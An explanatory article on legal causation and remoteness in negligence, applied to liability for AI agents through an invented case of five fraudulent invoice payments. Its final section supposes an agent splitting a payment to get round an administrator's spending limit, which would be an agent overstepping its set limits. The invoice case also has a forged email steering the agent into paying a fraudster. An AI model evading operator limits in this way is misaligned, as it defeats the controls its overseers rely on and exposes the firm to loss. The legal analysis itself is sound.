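# When a human action makes someone legally responsible for what an AI agent does

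## What is a legal cause, and where do people touch an AI agent's work?

A legal cause is an act, or a failure to act, that a court treats as close enough to a harm to make the person behind it legally responsible for that harm. Almost every harm has many causes in the everyday sense, but only a few of them are legal causes. English lawyers discuss the subject as causation and remoteness, and American lawyers call it "proximate cause". The question now matters for AI agents. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions in the world over several steps, such as sending, buying or deleting. People start the agent's work, choose its permissions, approve some of its actions and monitor the rest, so each of them can blame the others when something goes wrong.

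The question of who is liable for harm caused by AI predates agents. Botero Arcila (2023), in *AI Liability in Europe*, starts with a person hit by a Tesla on autopilot and asks whether the safety driver or the carmaker should pay. In a second example, an AI tool discriminates unfairly while a human resources professional supervises it, and the tool's developer, the company that bought it or the supervisor might be liable. In both examples, the software caused the alleged harm while a person had some power over it.

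AI agents have no legal personality, as Solicitors Journal explained in a 2026 overview. They cannot own property or be held liable, so a court has to trace the loss to a person or a company. The overview found no court decision directly on point. The nearest thing to guidance in England is Lavy, Munden and colleagues' *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a non-binding legal statement published in July 2026 by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that explains how English law applies to new technology. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the statement concludes that existing law can generally deal with AI harms, that contracts will settle most disputes between businesses that supply and use AI, and that negligence is the main basis for a claim where no contract applies.

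### How a negligence claim is built

Negligence is the part of civil law that makes people pay for harm they cause by carelessness. Judges divide it up in slightly different ways. One convenient version comes from Lord Burrows, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, whose questions Hodge Jones & Allen's *Khan V Meadows* sets out. Five of them matter here:

- Duty: did the defendant owe the claimant a duty to take care?
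- Breach: did the defendant take less care than the law required?
- Factual cause: did the breach in fact bring about the loss?
- Legal cause: did the breach also cause the loss in law, or did some later act or event break the link?
- Remoteness: was the loss of a kind that nobody could reasonably have foreseen?

The meaning of "legal causation" varies. English judges often use the term only for the question about later acts. In the wider sense, a legal cause is a factual cause that neither later acts nor remoteness rules out.

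The "but for" test for factual cause asks whether the loss would have happened but for the defendant's breach. According to Stewarts' *Causation* (2021), the claimant need only show that the loss would more likely than not have been avoided. The standard illustration is *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital Management Committee* (1968). A night watchman went to a hospital with stomach pains and vomiting, and the staff carelessly sent him home. He died of arsenic poisoning the same day. His widow lost her claim because the judge found that he would have died even if the hospital had admitted him.

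A court applying the test compares what happened with what would have happened if the defendant had been careful. In the watchman's case, the judge asked how the man would have fared if the hospital had taken proper care, not if it had never existed. Likewise, asking whether a harm would have happened without the AI agent is the right comparison only if using the agent at all was the careless act.

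The "but for" test excludes some people but still counts far too many as causes. A supplier who gives a firm its first computer is a "but for" cause of everything the firm later does with it. As the US Supreme Court said in *CSX Transportation, Inc. v. McBride* (2011), "Injuries have countless causes, and not all should give rise to legal liability." English law narrows liability with five principles, which Kemeny's *Too remote, or not too remote?* (2024) takes from a UK Supreme Court judgment. They are the scope of the defendant's duty, remoteness, an intervening cause, the claimant's failure to limit the loss, and the claimant's own carelessness.

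*Khan v Meadows* (2021), a UK Supreme Court case, shows that someone can cause a loss without being liable for it. Ms Meadows asked her doctors' practice whether she carried the gene for haemophilia, a bleeding disorder, and Dr Khan negligently led her to believe that she did not. Ms Meadows later had a son with both haemophilia and autism, which are unrelated. With correct advice, she would have had the pregnancy tested and ended it, so the doctor's mistake was a "but for" cause of the boy's birth and of the cost of caring for both conditions. The High Court awarded the costs of both, but the Supreme Court unanimously allowed only those of haemophilia.

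The judges reasoned that Ms Meadows had gone to the practice about one risk, and the doctor's duty covered only that risk. They checked the result by supposing that the advice had been true. If Ms Meadows had not been a carrier, the boy would still have had autism, so the cost of his autism did not result from the error in the advice.

*Khan* concerned professional advice, but applying it to the people around an AI agent is a small extension that looks sound. The purpose of a check would then matter as much as whether it would have worked. If a firm asks an employee to approve an agent's payments only to keep spending within budget, a payment to a false payee may fall outside what the employee was there to prevent, even though a refusal would have stopped it.

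What counts as a legal cause is partly a matter of choice. In *CSX*, a locomotive engineer who hurt his hand operating a brake sued under a federal statute for railway workers, which covers injuries "resulting in whole or in part" from a railway's negligence. The US Supreme Court held that it was enough for the negligence to have played any part, however small. Under ordinary American negligence law, he would have faced a stricter test of proximate cause, but Congress had relaxed the test to protect workers in a dangerous trade. A legislature could do the same for people whom AI agents harm, so any answer drawn from the common law could change.

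The claimant must prove the breach and the factual cause. In England, the burden then seems to shift to the defendant. In *Armstead v Royal & Sun Alliance Insurance Company Ltd* (2024), the UK Supreme Court decided that a defendant who calls a loss too remote must prove it. The judges took the same view of intervening acts, while admitting that earlier authorities disagreed. They thought it fair that a proven wrongdoer should have to show why it need not pay, and inefficient to make victims rebut every excuse in advance. Neyers (2024), in *Unforeseen Damage in the Supreme Court*, asked whether the judges had confused the legal burden, which decides who loses when the evidence is evenly balanced, with the tactical pressure to produce some evidence during a trial.

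The ruling could matter a good deal for AI agents. A company that sells an agent and argues that the customer's own employee approved its action would have to prove that the approval broke the chain of causation. The company would need records of what the employee saw and did.

### Three roles and four touchpoints

Many businesses are involved in an AI agent. According to Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, the Taskforce's statement sorts them into data providers, developers of general-purpose models, developers of applications, hosting suppliers and users, alongside the third parties whom the AI affects. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy paper on agents and liability, uses only two groups, developers and users. Two groups are too few for tracing a cause, because the person who decides what an agent may do is often not the one who gives it a task.

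Three roles are enough to describe the people involved. The developer builds the model or the agent product. The operator is the person or organisation that sets up an agent and runs it for its own purposes. The user gives the agent a particular task, and is often the operator or one of its employees. A freelancer who sets up an agent to handle her own inbox is both operator and user. In a large company, hundreds of users may share an agent whose settings they have never seen.

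These people affect what the agent does at four touchpoints:

- Launch. Someone starts the agent and gives it a goal. At that moment nobody knows exactly which steps it will take.
- Configuration. Someone decides which accounts and tools the agent can reach, what limits apply and when it must stop to ask.
- Approval. The agent proposes an action and waits, and someone says yes or no. Of the four, this is the only one at which a person passes judgment on a specific action before it happens.
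- Monitoring. Someone watches the agent's activity, live or in a log, with the power to step in. Here the complaint is usually that the person did nothing.

Interface's paper ranks agents on five levels of autonomy and proposes that liability should move from user to developer as the level rises, much as British law on self-driving vehicles moves it away from the person in the driver's seat. It is sensible for responsibility to follow control, and much of the case law reflects the same idea. But a level describes an agent as a whole, while a court has to decide about one loss and what particular people did about it. The same agent can send one payment to a clerk for approval and make the next by itself. The safeguards Interface lists, including approval steps for risky actions, live monitoring and an emergency override, are all places where a person could have acted differently.

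### Five payments to a fraudster

In this invented case, one loss involves all four touchpoints. A firm's owner starts an agent that pays the firm's invoices. An administrator gives the agent the firm's bank credentials and sets a limit of €10,000 per payment. A clerk approves payments in batches, and a manager watches the log. A forged email leads the agent to pay a fraudster €48,000 in five payments of €9,600.

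The fraudster is plainly liable. But fraudsters tend to vanish with the money, and the practical question is who else must bear the loss.

The "but for" test settles little in this case. If the owner was careless to use an agent for this work, the test depends on what a careful owner would have done instead. Perhaps the clerk would have paid invoices by hand, and perhaps the same email would have fooled the clerk. In that case starting the agent made no difference, just as admitting the watchman would have made none. The administrator's limit raises a similar doubt. A limit of €5,000 per payment might simply have led to ten payments of €4,800, while a limit of €10,000 per day would have let through only one payment of €9,600 on any day. So whether the setting was a factual cause depends on which setting a careful administrator would have chosen.

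The causal link is easier to see for the clerk, because a phone call to the real supplier would probably have exposed the fraud. For the manager, the link depends on whether the log showed something odd in time to stop the agent after the first payment, which would have saved €38,400.

The developer also belongs on the list. Suppose it built an agent that accepts new bank details from an email without checking them. A court might well call that careless, and a better design might have prevented the loss. So all five could be factual causes of at least part of the €48,000 loss, and the test doesn't rank them. Remoteness probably wouldn't narrow the list either, because forged invoices are a familiar kind of fraud that anyone who builds or runs a payment agent can foresee.

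The kind of loss is a separate obstacle. The claimant in *Armstead* was driving a hire car when a careless van driver hit it, and she recovered the £1,560 she owed the hire company for the time the car was off the road. She succeeded because her financial loss followed from damage to a car in her possession. The UK Supreme Court confirmed that negligence law does not normally compensate "pure economic loss", which is financial loss that does not follow from physical damage. In the invoice case, the firm lost money, but nothing was damaged. To recover from the developer, the firm would probably need a contract, or a relationship in which the developer had taken on responsibility for the firm's money. Contract claims have a different remoteness rule but also raise questions of causation, so the firm would still have to deal with what its own people did.

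If the money belonged to one of the firm's clients, the client would most likely sue the firm rather than the clerk. An employer can be liable for an employee's wrongful use of AI, as Whittaker notes, but nobody can be liable in that way for the AI's own conduct, because the AI is not a legal person. People outside the firm therefore tend to treat the acts of the owner, the administrator, the clerk and the manager as the firm's acts.

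### One approval, two effects

The clerk's approval can play two roles in a lawsuit. If the client sues the firm, the client would trace the loss to the clerk's approval of five bad payments without checking them. If the firm sues the developer instead, the developer would argue that, whatever was wrong with the agent, a person looked at the payments and let them through. The approval would then be an intervening act, one that comes between the developer's conduct and the harm, and the developer would hope that it breaks the chain of causation.

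A careless act can make someone liable without freeing the person who acted earlier, because courts require more than ordinary carelessness to break the chain of causation. For example, when a driver injures someone and a doctor then makes the injury worse, the driver usually stays liable. CLIC's *Legal causation*, a guide to Hong Kong law for the public, says that poor treatment breaks the chain only if it is grossly negligent. A doctor who makes a lesser but still careless mistake can be liable for the extra injury while the driver remains liable too. Similarly, a careless approval could make the firm liable to its client and still leave the developer liable to the firm.

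A human action can also break the chain of causation without making anyone else liable. Suppose the owner had personally approved the payments, which came from the firm's own money. Nobody would have a claim against the owner for that. But a claimant's own unreasonable conduct can break the chain, so the approval might defeat the firm's claim against the developer. In that case, the firm would bear the whole loss.

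The burden of proof also differs. The client would have to prove that the approval was careless and made a difference. The developer, if *Armstead* is right about intervening acts, would have to prove that the approval broke the chain of causation. A log showing that the clerk approved the whole batch in four seconds would help the client but hurt the developer's case, because it suggests that no one really decided anything.

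Each of these acts can make the person who did it legally responsible, and it can also relieve others, but only those who acted earlier. The owner's launch might relieve the developer but not the clerk, who acted later. The clerk's approval might relieve everyone else except the manager, who acted after the clerk. Which of these acts, if any, is the legal cause of the €48,000 loss, and does any of them relieve the developer of responsibility?

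## Which tests decide whether a later act breaks the chain of causation?

English and American courts use at least five tests to decide whether a later act breaks the chain of causation, and a judge may draw on two or three in one judgment without saying which decides the case. The tests include whether the later act was a free and informed choice, whether it was foreseeable, how unreasonable it was, whether the harm fell within the risk that made the earlier conduct wrongful, and whether the later event was ordinary or extraordinary.

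English lawyers call an act that breaks the chain a *novus actus interveniens*, Latin for a new act that comes between. In *Clay v TUI UK Ltd* (2018), the Court of Appeal, England's second-highest court, said the later act must have "eclipsed" the earlier wrong and become the sole effective cause of the harm, even though the earlier wrong may still be a "but for" cause. This standard is demanding, which is why so many careless later acts leave the earlier wrongdoer liable. The question is also partly one of law. Lord Justice Buxton said in *Roberts and Another v Bettany and Another* (2001) that the court must be satisfied, as a matter of law, that the later act was enough to excuse the defendant.

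### A free, deliberate and informed act

On this view, a person who freely chooses to do something is the cause of it, even if someone else supplied the opportunity. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the standard account in *Causation in the Law* (2nd ed., 1985). They wrote that the "free, deliberate, and informed intervention of a second person" normally relieves the first person of criminal responsibility, provided that the second person intends to exploit the situation and the two are not acting together.

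The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, applied this idea strictly in *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007). *Manslaughter; Causation* (2008) recounts that Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin for a man, who injected himself and died. A jury convicted Kennedy of manslaughter, but the House of Lords quashed the conviction. A later Court of Appeal judgment, published by The National Archives, quotes the Lords' ruling that a supplier is "never" guilty of manslaughter when "a fully informed and responsible adult" freely injects the drug and dies.

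Kennedy had warned the man to take care not to go to sleep permanently, so he evidently foresaw the danger. His foresight made no difference, because the man knew the facts and chose for himself.

Each of Hart and Honoré's three adjectives limits the rule. If Kennedy had lied about what was in the syringe, the injection would not have been informed, and a threat would have made it unfree. Illness can also make an act unfree. In *Corr v IBC Vehicles* (2008), a man became severely depressed after an accident at work and killed himself, and the House of Lords held his employer liable for the death. For AI agents, "informed" is the adjective most likely to cause problems, because a person who approves an action may know only what the agent has displayed.

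Civil courts also use the test, though less strictly. In *Topp v London Country Bus* (1993), a bus company left a minibus unlocked near a pub, with the key in the ignition. A thief drove it away and killed a cyclist. The Court of Appeal rejected the claim against the company. In its judgment, published on the legal database BAILII, the court relied on Lord Goff's proposition that even someone at fault is not responsible for an injury that a stranger deliberately chooses to inflict.

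Lord Goff's proposition can't be the whole law of negligence, though, because some people have the job of stopping others from doing deliberate harm.

### Was the later act foreseeable, or likely?

Three officers had that job in *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co Ltd* (1970). They took a party of young offenders to an island in Poole Harbour on a training exercise, with instructions to keep them under control. According to the claim, the officers went to bed, and seven offenders escaped during the night, boarded a yacht and crashed it into another. The owners of the damaged yacht sued the Home Office, the government department responsible. All seven escapers had criminal records, and five had escaped from custody before. The House of Lords assumed for the purposes of the appeal that these facts were true, and held that the Home Office could be liable.

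The escapers chose to take the yacht as freely as the man in *Kennedy* chose to inject himself, but Lord Reid, one of the judges, used a different test. He said that a human act between the carelessness and the loss breaks the chain unless it was "something very likely to happen". If it was, it does not matter whether the act was innocent or criminal. A foreseeable possibility is not enough. He pointed out that someone who buys a lottery ticket can foresee winning a very large prize, but nobody would call the prize a natural and probable result of buying the ticket.

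Lord Reid cited a Scottish case from 1889 as authority. A promoter had advertised that a balloon would come down at a recreation ground. It landed in a farmer's field nearby, and the crowd broke in and ruined the crops. The promoter hadn't wanted the crowd in the field, but the judges thought nothing else could have been expected. They allowed the farmer's claim to go ahead.

In *Causation, Care and Criminals*, Weinrib found it startling that Lord Reid had replaced foreseeability with likelihood, and noted that he relied on only two of the many cases on intervening acts. The criticism is fair. Lord Reid also moves from "very likely" to "likely" within a few lines, and the difference could decide a claim. The choice between foreseeability and likelihood matters too. If a tired clerk approves one bad payment in five, anyone who designs the approval screen can foresee that mistake, but it is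 not likely on any given payment.

The Court of Appeal returned to foreseeability in *Knightley v Johns* (1981). Mr Johns carelessly overturned his car near the exit of a one-way tunnel in Birmingham. A police inspector at the scene realised he had forgotten to close the tunnel to traffic. He told two constables to go back and close it, and they rode their motorcycles through the tunnel the wrong way, round a blind bend. One of them, Constable Knightley, collided with an oncoming car near the entrance. Going round by the surface roads would have taken about three and a half minutes.

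The trial judge held Mr Johns alone liable. The Court of Appeal disagreed and held that the inspector had been negligent and that what he did broke the chain between the crash and the constable's injuries. The judges asked whether the whole sequence of events was a natural and probable result of the crash, meaning a reasonably foreseeable one. Some mistakes by rescuers are easy to foresee, but the judges found too many in this case for the whole sequence to be reasonably foreseeable.

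Lord Justice Stephenson added that negligent conduct breaks the chain more readily than blameless conduct, and positive acts more readily than inaction. Simester (2017) goes further in *Causation in (Criminal) Law* and argues that an omission cannot break a chain by itself, because it only fails to interrupt what is already happening. If so, a developer who wants to escape liability has a better argument when someone clicked "approve" than when someone failed to read a log.

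### How unreasonable was it?

Lord Reid's decision in *Dorset Yacht* is hard to reconcile with his decision a year earlier in *McKew v Holland* (1969). In *McKew*, an employer's negligence left a man with a leg that gave way without warning. Thompsons' *When does a risky act break the chain of causation* describes how he went down a long, steep flight of stairs with no handrail and broke his ankle when his leg gave way. The House of Lords refused to make the employer pay for the broken ankle.

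*What constitutes a novus actus interveniens?*, by Cooper, quotes Lord Reid's explanation that the employer would have been liable for the second injury too if the man's leg had given way while he was taking reasonable care. But the man had acted unreasonably, and that broke the chain of causation. Lord Reid accepted that an active man with such an injury might well take an unreasonable risk, so foreseeability alone did not keep the employer liable.

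"Unreasonable" has to mean more than careless here. When claimants are merely careless about their own safety, courts usually leave the chain intact and reduce the compensation by a percentage, under the rule of contributory negligence. The Court of Appeal did so in *Spencer v Wincanton Holdings Ltd (Wincanton Logistics Ltd)* (2009). Mr Spencer had lost a leg as a result of an accident at work. When he later stopped for petrol, he steadied himself against the car instead of using his artificial leg or his sticks. He tripped on a raised manhole cover, and the fall put him in a wheelchair for life. The employer had to pay for the fall as well, less one third for Mr Spencer's own carelessness.

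Lord Justice Sedley observed that the word "unreasonable" covers everything from irrationality to simple incaution. He thought the real issue was when it becomes unfair to keep holding the defendant responsible, but fairness gives little guidance. In *Sparrow v Andre* (2016), a driver got out to look at minor damage from a collision and left the brake off. His car began to roll with his children inside, and he lost a leg as a result of trying to stop it. The judge still held the other driver liable for the injury but cut the compensation by 60%. Cooper thinks the result is consistent with the authorities but describes such cases as nearly impossible to predict.

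*Clay* was a close case. Mr Clay, his wife and his parents were having a late drink on his parents' hotel balcony in Tenerife. He shut the door to keep insects out, and it locked behind them. After about half an hour of trying to attract attention, he tried to step across to his own balcony. The gap between the ledges was only 78 centimetres, but the ledge he stood on was a decorative one made of polystyrene coated in cement. It gave way and he fell about 20 feet, fracturing his skull. He sued the holiday company over the faulty lock.

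The Court of Appeal set out three considerations that often matter:

- The more foreseeable the later conduct was, the less likely it is to break the chain.
- The more unreasonable it was, the more likely it is to break the chain, and several cases require a high degree of unreasonableness.
- The more deliberate, informed and free it was, the more likely it is to break the chain.

So courts now weigh three of the tests together. Mr Clay lost on all three. Nobody had tried to cross those ledges in the hotel's 22 years of operation, the danger was obvious and life-threatening, and he had thought about it before he moved. The majority contrasted his case with *Sayers v Harlow* (1958), in which a woman locked in a public lavatory tried to climb out and slipped on a toilet roll. The council was liable, with her damages reduced by 25%, because her inconvenience was great and the risk she took was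 slight.

Lord Justice Moylan dissented. In his view, Mr Clay and his father were sensible people who had looked at the ledge and thought it strong, and he suspected that the trial judge had judged them with hindsight. He also found it odd that the same step could break the chain of causation from the lock but not from the ledge. The trial judge would have let Mr Clay recover damages, reduced by 45%, if the ledge itself had fallen below local standards.

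In *Aaron Haley v Newcold Ltd* (2025), a county court decision, a forklift had crushed a man's foot at work, and five years later he chose to have the leg amputated below the knee. The experts had put the risk of amputation at between 5% and 10%, so the judge accepted that it was foreseeable. But about two weeks before the operation, the man had played Airsoft, a combat game, and he hadn't told his surgeons. According to Kennedys' *Court holds amputation not related to accident at work*, written by the employer's solicitors, the judge found his conduct so wholly unreasonable that it broke the chain of causation. The surgeons' agreement to operate did not change this, because they had not known all the facts. The judge also held that the employer had to prove the break, in line with what the UK Supreme Court had said in *Armstead*.

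Hong Kong and English sources differ on how serious a later mistake by someone other than the claimant must be to break the chain when the mistake is in medical treatment. CLIC's Hong Kong guide says the treatment must be grossly negligent. English law is less rigid. The law firm DAC Beachcroft reports that Mr Justice Baker held in *Jenkinson v Hertfordshire* that there is no such special rule for medical interventions. Gross negligence is still a strong sign that the chain has broken, but a defendant may try to prove a break without it.

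### Did the harm come from the risk that made the conduct wrongful?

The odd result in *Clay* makes sense given the purpose of each safety standard. A standard for strong ledges protects people who stand on them, while one for door locks has little to do with falls. American law has turned this reasoning into a general test.

The main American statements are in the Restatements, summaries of the common law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, academics and practising lawyers. They do not bind courts, but judges often follow them. Section 442 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965) lists six considerations:

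- whether the later force brought about a different kind of harm from the one that the defendant's negligence would otherwise have caused
- whether it looks extraordinary after the event
- whether it operated independently of the situation that the defendant had created
- whether it was due to someone's act or to a failure to act
- whether that person wronged the victim and is liable for it
- how blameworthy that person was

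The list assigns no weights, so two judges can go through it carefully and disagree.

The *Restatement (Third)* (2010) replaced the earlier test with a simpler one. Under section 29, defendants are liable only for harms that result from the risks that made their conduct wrongful. Section 34 applies the same limit when someone else's independent act, or a force of nature, is also a factual cause of the harm. In one of the Restatement's illustrations, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it and breaks a toe. The hunter was careless because the gun might go off, so he is not liable for an injury caused by its weight.

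The leading example of this reasoning, *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting Corp.* (1980), is older than section 29. Mr Derdiarian was sealing a gas main in a New York street when a driver who had not taken his epilepsy medicine had a seizure. The car went through a flimsy wooden barrier, hit Mr Derdiarian and covered him in liquid enamel heated to 400 degrees Fahrenheit. The contractor in charge of the site argued that the driver was the real cause. New York's highest court disagreed. A proper barrier was needed because a car might enter the site and hit a worker, which is what happened. The contractor did not have to foresee the seizure or the enamel.

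To use the test, a court works out what the defendant did wrong and which dangers made it wrong, then asks whether the harm was an example of one of those dangers. English courts sometimes reason this way. In CLIC's example, a decorator goes out and leaves a house unlocked, and a thief walks in. The thief's act is free, deliberate and informed, but the decorator is liable because his duty to lock the door was meant to keep thieves out. The UK Supreme Court used closely related reasoning in *Khan v Meadows*, where a doctor's duty covered the risk of haemophilia but not of autism.

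Much depends on how broadly a court describes the danger. If the contractor had to guard against cars entering the site, the driver's seizure makes no difference, but if it only had to guard against drivers who misread the road signs, it has a defence. The broader description was clearly more sensible in *Derdiarian*, but the choice won't always be so obvious.

### Ordinary and extraordinary events

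The broadest English test comes from a pollution case, *Empress Car Company (Abertillery) Ltd v National Rivers Authority* (1998). The company kept diesel in a tank in a yard that drained into a river. A low wall around the tank would have held any spill, but the company had run a pipe from the tank to a drum outside the wall, and the tap had no lock. In March 1995 someone opened the tap, the drum overflowed and the diesel ran into the river. Nobody found out who had done it. It might have been an employee, but some local people were hostile to the company, and a public inquiry into a disputed footpath was due to open the next day.

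The House of Lords upheld the company's conviction for causing the pollution. The offence was one of strict liability, so the prosecution didn't have to prove carelessness. Lord Hoffmann distinguished later acts that are a normal fact of life, such as vandalism, from extraordinary ones, such as a terrorist attack on the tank. Only an extraordinary act would prevent the company from being a cause. The company could be a cause even if it couldn't have foreseen this particular intruder, as long as intruders of that sort are common enough.

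Lord Hoffmann also took a broad view of what counts as doing something. Earlier judges had acquitted a landowner whose lagoons leaked and a council whose sewer became blocked, because neither had done a positive act. He thought those decisions far too narrow, since a person who maintains a lagoon or runs a sewage system is doing something, even if someone else's act is the immediate cause of the leak. It would be hard to argue that a company that keeps an AI agent running is not also doing something.

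If a vandal opened the tap, his act was free, deliberate and informed, so under the rule in *Kennedy* it would have relieved the company of liability. The House of Lords addressed this conflict in *Kennedy*, saying that *Empress* concerned one pollution offence and had not laid down general rules of causation for the criminal law. The ordinary-or-extraordinary test therefore now has a much narrower use in English criminal law, though it may still suit other statutes that impose strict liability for dangerous things. Any statute that made operators strictly liable for their AI agents would again raise the question of whether the test applies.

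### Remoteness: the kind of harm and the route it took

Even if no later act breaks the chain, the loss may be too remote. Until 1961, English law made a careless person pay for all the direct consequences of a mistake, foreseeable or not. The rule came from *Re Polemis* (1921), where workers dropped a plank into a ship's hold, a spark ignited petrol vapour and the fire destroyed the ship. The people who had hired the ship were liable for the whole loss.

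*The Wagon Mound (No 1)* (1961) changed the test to whether the kind of damage was reasonably foreseeable. The crew of a ship of that name carelessly spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour, and the oil drifted to a wharf where welders were working. The wharf's manager stopped the work, asked whether the oil was dangerous and then let the welding go on. Molten metal set fire to some floating cotton waste, which ignited the oil, and the fire badly damaged the wharf. The trial judge found that the defendants could not reasonably have known that such oil would burn on water. The Privy Council, the London court that then heard appeals from Australia, held that the defendants were not liable for the fire, because it was a different kind of damage from the foreseeable fouling of slipways by oil.

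How the harm came about usually matters much less. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left paraffin lamps around an open manhole. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 8 Interactive key cases* explains that a boy dropped one of the lamps, and the resulting explosion and fire burned him badly. The boy won even though nobody would have predicted the explosion, because a lamp was a known source of danger and burns were what one would expect from it.

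Some months later, the Court of Appeal reached what looks like the opposite result in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Company Limited* (1963). Someone at a factory knocked an asbestos cement cover into a vat of molten liquid at about 800°C. The splash hurt nobody, but a minute or two later a then-unknown chemical reaction made the liquid erupt, burning Mr Doughty, who was standing nearby. He lost because the judges refused to treat the eruption as a variant of a splash, which could foreseeably have burned someone.

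The two cases are difficult to reconcile. If the relevant kind of harm was "burns", Mr Doughty should have won too. The best defence of the decision against him is that the foreseeable danger, splashing, had passed before he was hurt. Later judges have mostly followed *Hughes*. Lord Rodger summed up the law in a passage that Lord Justice Moylan quotes in *Clay*. If the injury is of a foreseeable kind, the defendant is liable even if it is worse than expected or came about in an unforeseeable way. In *Jolley v Sutton*, a council had left an old boat on its land, and a boy was paralysed when it slipped off a jack as he tried to repair it. The council was liable because some physical injury to a child was foreseeable.

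In the invoice case, then, nobody had to foresee the exact forged email.

| Test | Case | Facts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free, deliberate and informed act | *Kennedy (No 2)* | Man injects heroin that Kennedy prepared, and dies | Chain broken |
| Likelihood of the later act | *Dorset Yacht* | Young offenders escape while officers sleep, and damage a yacht | Chain intact, on assumed facts |
| Foreseeability of the later act | *Knightley* | After a crash, police ride the wrong way through a tunnel | Chain broken |
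| Unreasonableness | *McKew* | Man with a weak leg takes steep stairs without a handrail | Chain broken |
| Unreasonableness | *Spencer* | Man with one leg trips at a petrol station | Chain intact, one-third reduction |
| Several factors weighed together | *Clay* | Man locked out on a balcony steps onto a weak ledge | Chain broken, one judge dissenting |
| Risk that made the conduct wrongful | *Derdiarian* | Driver has a seizure and enters a badly protected work site | Chain intact |
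| Ordinary or extraordinary event | *Empress* | Unknown person opens an unlocked diesel tap | Chain intact |
| Remoteness: kind of harm | *Wagon Mound (No 1)* | Spilled oil unexpectedly burns on water | Fire damage too remote |
| Remoteness: route | *Hughes* | Dropped lamp causes an unexpected explosion | Burns not too remote |
| Remoteness: route | *Doughty* | Cover falls into a vat, which later erupts | Burns too remote |

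### Where the tests disagree

*Lamb v Camden LBC* (1981) shows how far the tests can diverge. Work for Camden council broke a water main outside Mrs Lamb's house in London. The water undermined the foundations, her tenant moved out, and squatters moved into the empty house. They did nearly £30,000 of damage, and she sued the council for it. The trial judge thought squatters were foreseeable but not likely.

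Mrs Lamb should have won on ordinary foreseeability. She also had a good case under the *Empress* test, since squatting in empty London houses was common in the 1970s. But Lord Reid's likelihood test was against her. The squatters acted freely and deliberately, and their behaviour was outrageous. The risk test was probably against her too, because breaking a water main is careless due to the danger from water. The Court of Appeal rejected her claim, with each of the three judges giving a different reason. Lord Denning openly relied on policy, reasoning that keeping squatters out was the owner's job and that owners could insure.

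In the invoice case, the clerk's approval doesn't break the chain of causation under any of the tests, as long as the clerk was only careless. Suppose the developer was at fault for letting the agent accept new bank details from an email, and the clerk approved the payments without looking properly. The approval was not informed, because the clerk didn't know the truth about the payee. Hurried approvals are foreseeable, probably likely, and certainly ordinary. The clerk's carelessness was not extreme, and payment to a fraudster is exactly the danger that made it careless to design the agent that way. The developer therefore can't escape liability on causation grounds.

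Suppose instead that the clerk was the fraudster's accomplice. The approval was then free, deliberate and informed, and also grossly unreasonable, so the developer would be relieved under both of those tests. The developer would not be relieved under the *Empress* test, because fraud by employees is a familiar fact of business. The foreseeability test could go either way, depending on whether the court asks about dishonest clerks in general or about this one. Under the risk test, the court would have to decide whether a careful developer would have checked bank details only to stop outsiders, or to stop dishonest insiders as well. An English court would probably side with the developer, because of Lord Goff's proposition about strangers' deliberate wrongs, unless the developer had undertaken to stop insiders.

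So the choice of test matters most when the later act was deliberate. When it was merely careless, the tests tend to agree, although under *Knightley* enough mistakes in a row can still break the chain.

### Is it all just policy?

Readers of *Lamb* may suspect that judges first decide who should pay and then pick the test that produces that result, and a good deal of evidence supports this. Merrills wrote in *Policy and Remoteness* that it is hard to imagine a clearer policy decision than *The Wagon Mound*. Whether an event counts as foreseeable also depends on how it is described. In *Clay*, it was easy to foresee that "someone might try to escape from the balcony", but not that "someone might stand on the ledge". In *Haley*, the employer accepted that a medically necessary amputation was foreseeable, but argued that an unnecessary one was not.

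Simester sets out a sharper version of the objection. If "he caused the harm" only means "he should be liable for the harm", then saying that he is liable because he caused it is a tautology. Lawyers could drop the word "cause" and argue directly about who should be liable.

His own answer is that some causation is plain physical fact. He compares two stabbing cases. In *Smith* (1959), a soldier stabbed another with a bayonet. Those carrying the victim dropped him twice on the way to the medical station, and the medical officer treated him wrongly, but he was still bleeding from the wound when he died. In *Jordan* (1956), the wound had largely healed, and the victim died because the hospital gave him a drug it knew he could not tolerate. A forensic scientist could tell these cases apart without any view about who deserved punishment, because the wound was still contributing to the death in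 *Smith* but not in *Jordan*.

But Simester concedes that when an act leads to harm through another person's choice, the rules rest partly on value judgments, and that criminal and civil law may reasonably make different ones. Cases involving AI agents are mostly of this kind. Tracing the physical events behind a bad payment is easy, but it settles almost nothing about whether the clerk is legally responsible.

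Lord Hoffmann said in *Empress* that nobody can sensibly answer a question about causation without knowing the purpose of the rule that raises it. A law meant to keep rivers clean can reasonably hold a company responsible for pollution caused by vandals, while manslaughter law has reasons not to hold someone responsible for the results of another adult's free choice. These are policy decisions about what each rule should cover, not about who should win each case. The tests have also produced results that few judges would have chosen out of sympathy. A heroin supplier escaped a manslaughter conviction, and in *Knightley* the driver who caused the original crash did not have to pay the injured constable.

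The objection is therefore right about the choice between tests and about close cases such as *Clay*, where one of the three judges would have decided the other way. But the tests do limit the result, because each depends on facts that the parties may or may not be able to prove, such as what the later person knew, whether they could have refused, and how common their mistake is. A judge who would like the developer to pay cannot easily call the clerk's approval uninformed if the log shows that the clerk opened a warning about the new bank details, read it for two minutes and approved the payment anyway.

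## Does the agent's own unexpected behaviour relieve the people behind it?

Under the little law and guidance that exists so far, an AI agent's unexpected behaviour rarely relieves the people behind it of legal responsibility. The main exception is behaviour of a kind that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, and whether the exception applies depends largely on how broadly a court describes that kind.

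Suppose the forged email in the invoice case asked for a single payment of €48,000, and the agent split it into five to get round the administrator's limit. Nobody told the agent to do that, so the owner, the administrator and the developer can all argue that the loss came from something the agent did by itself.

### The argument for relieving them

Much of what makes an agent useful also makes it hard to predict. In its draft statement on AI harms, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce defined AI as autonomous technology, meaning that nobody has determined its outputs in advance. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the Taskforce had three features in mind: an unpredictable link between input and output, opaque reasoning, and limited user control over the result.

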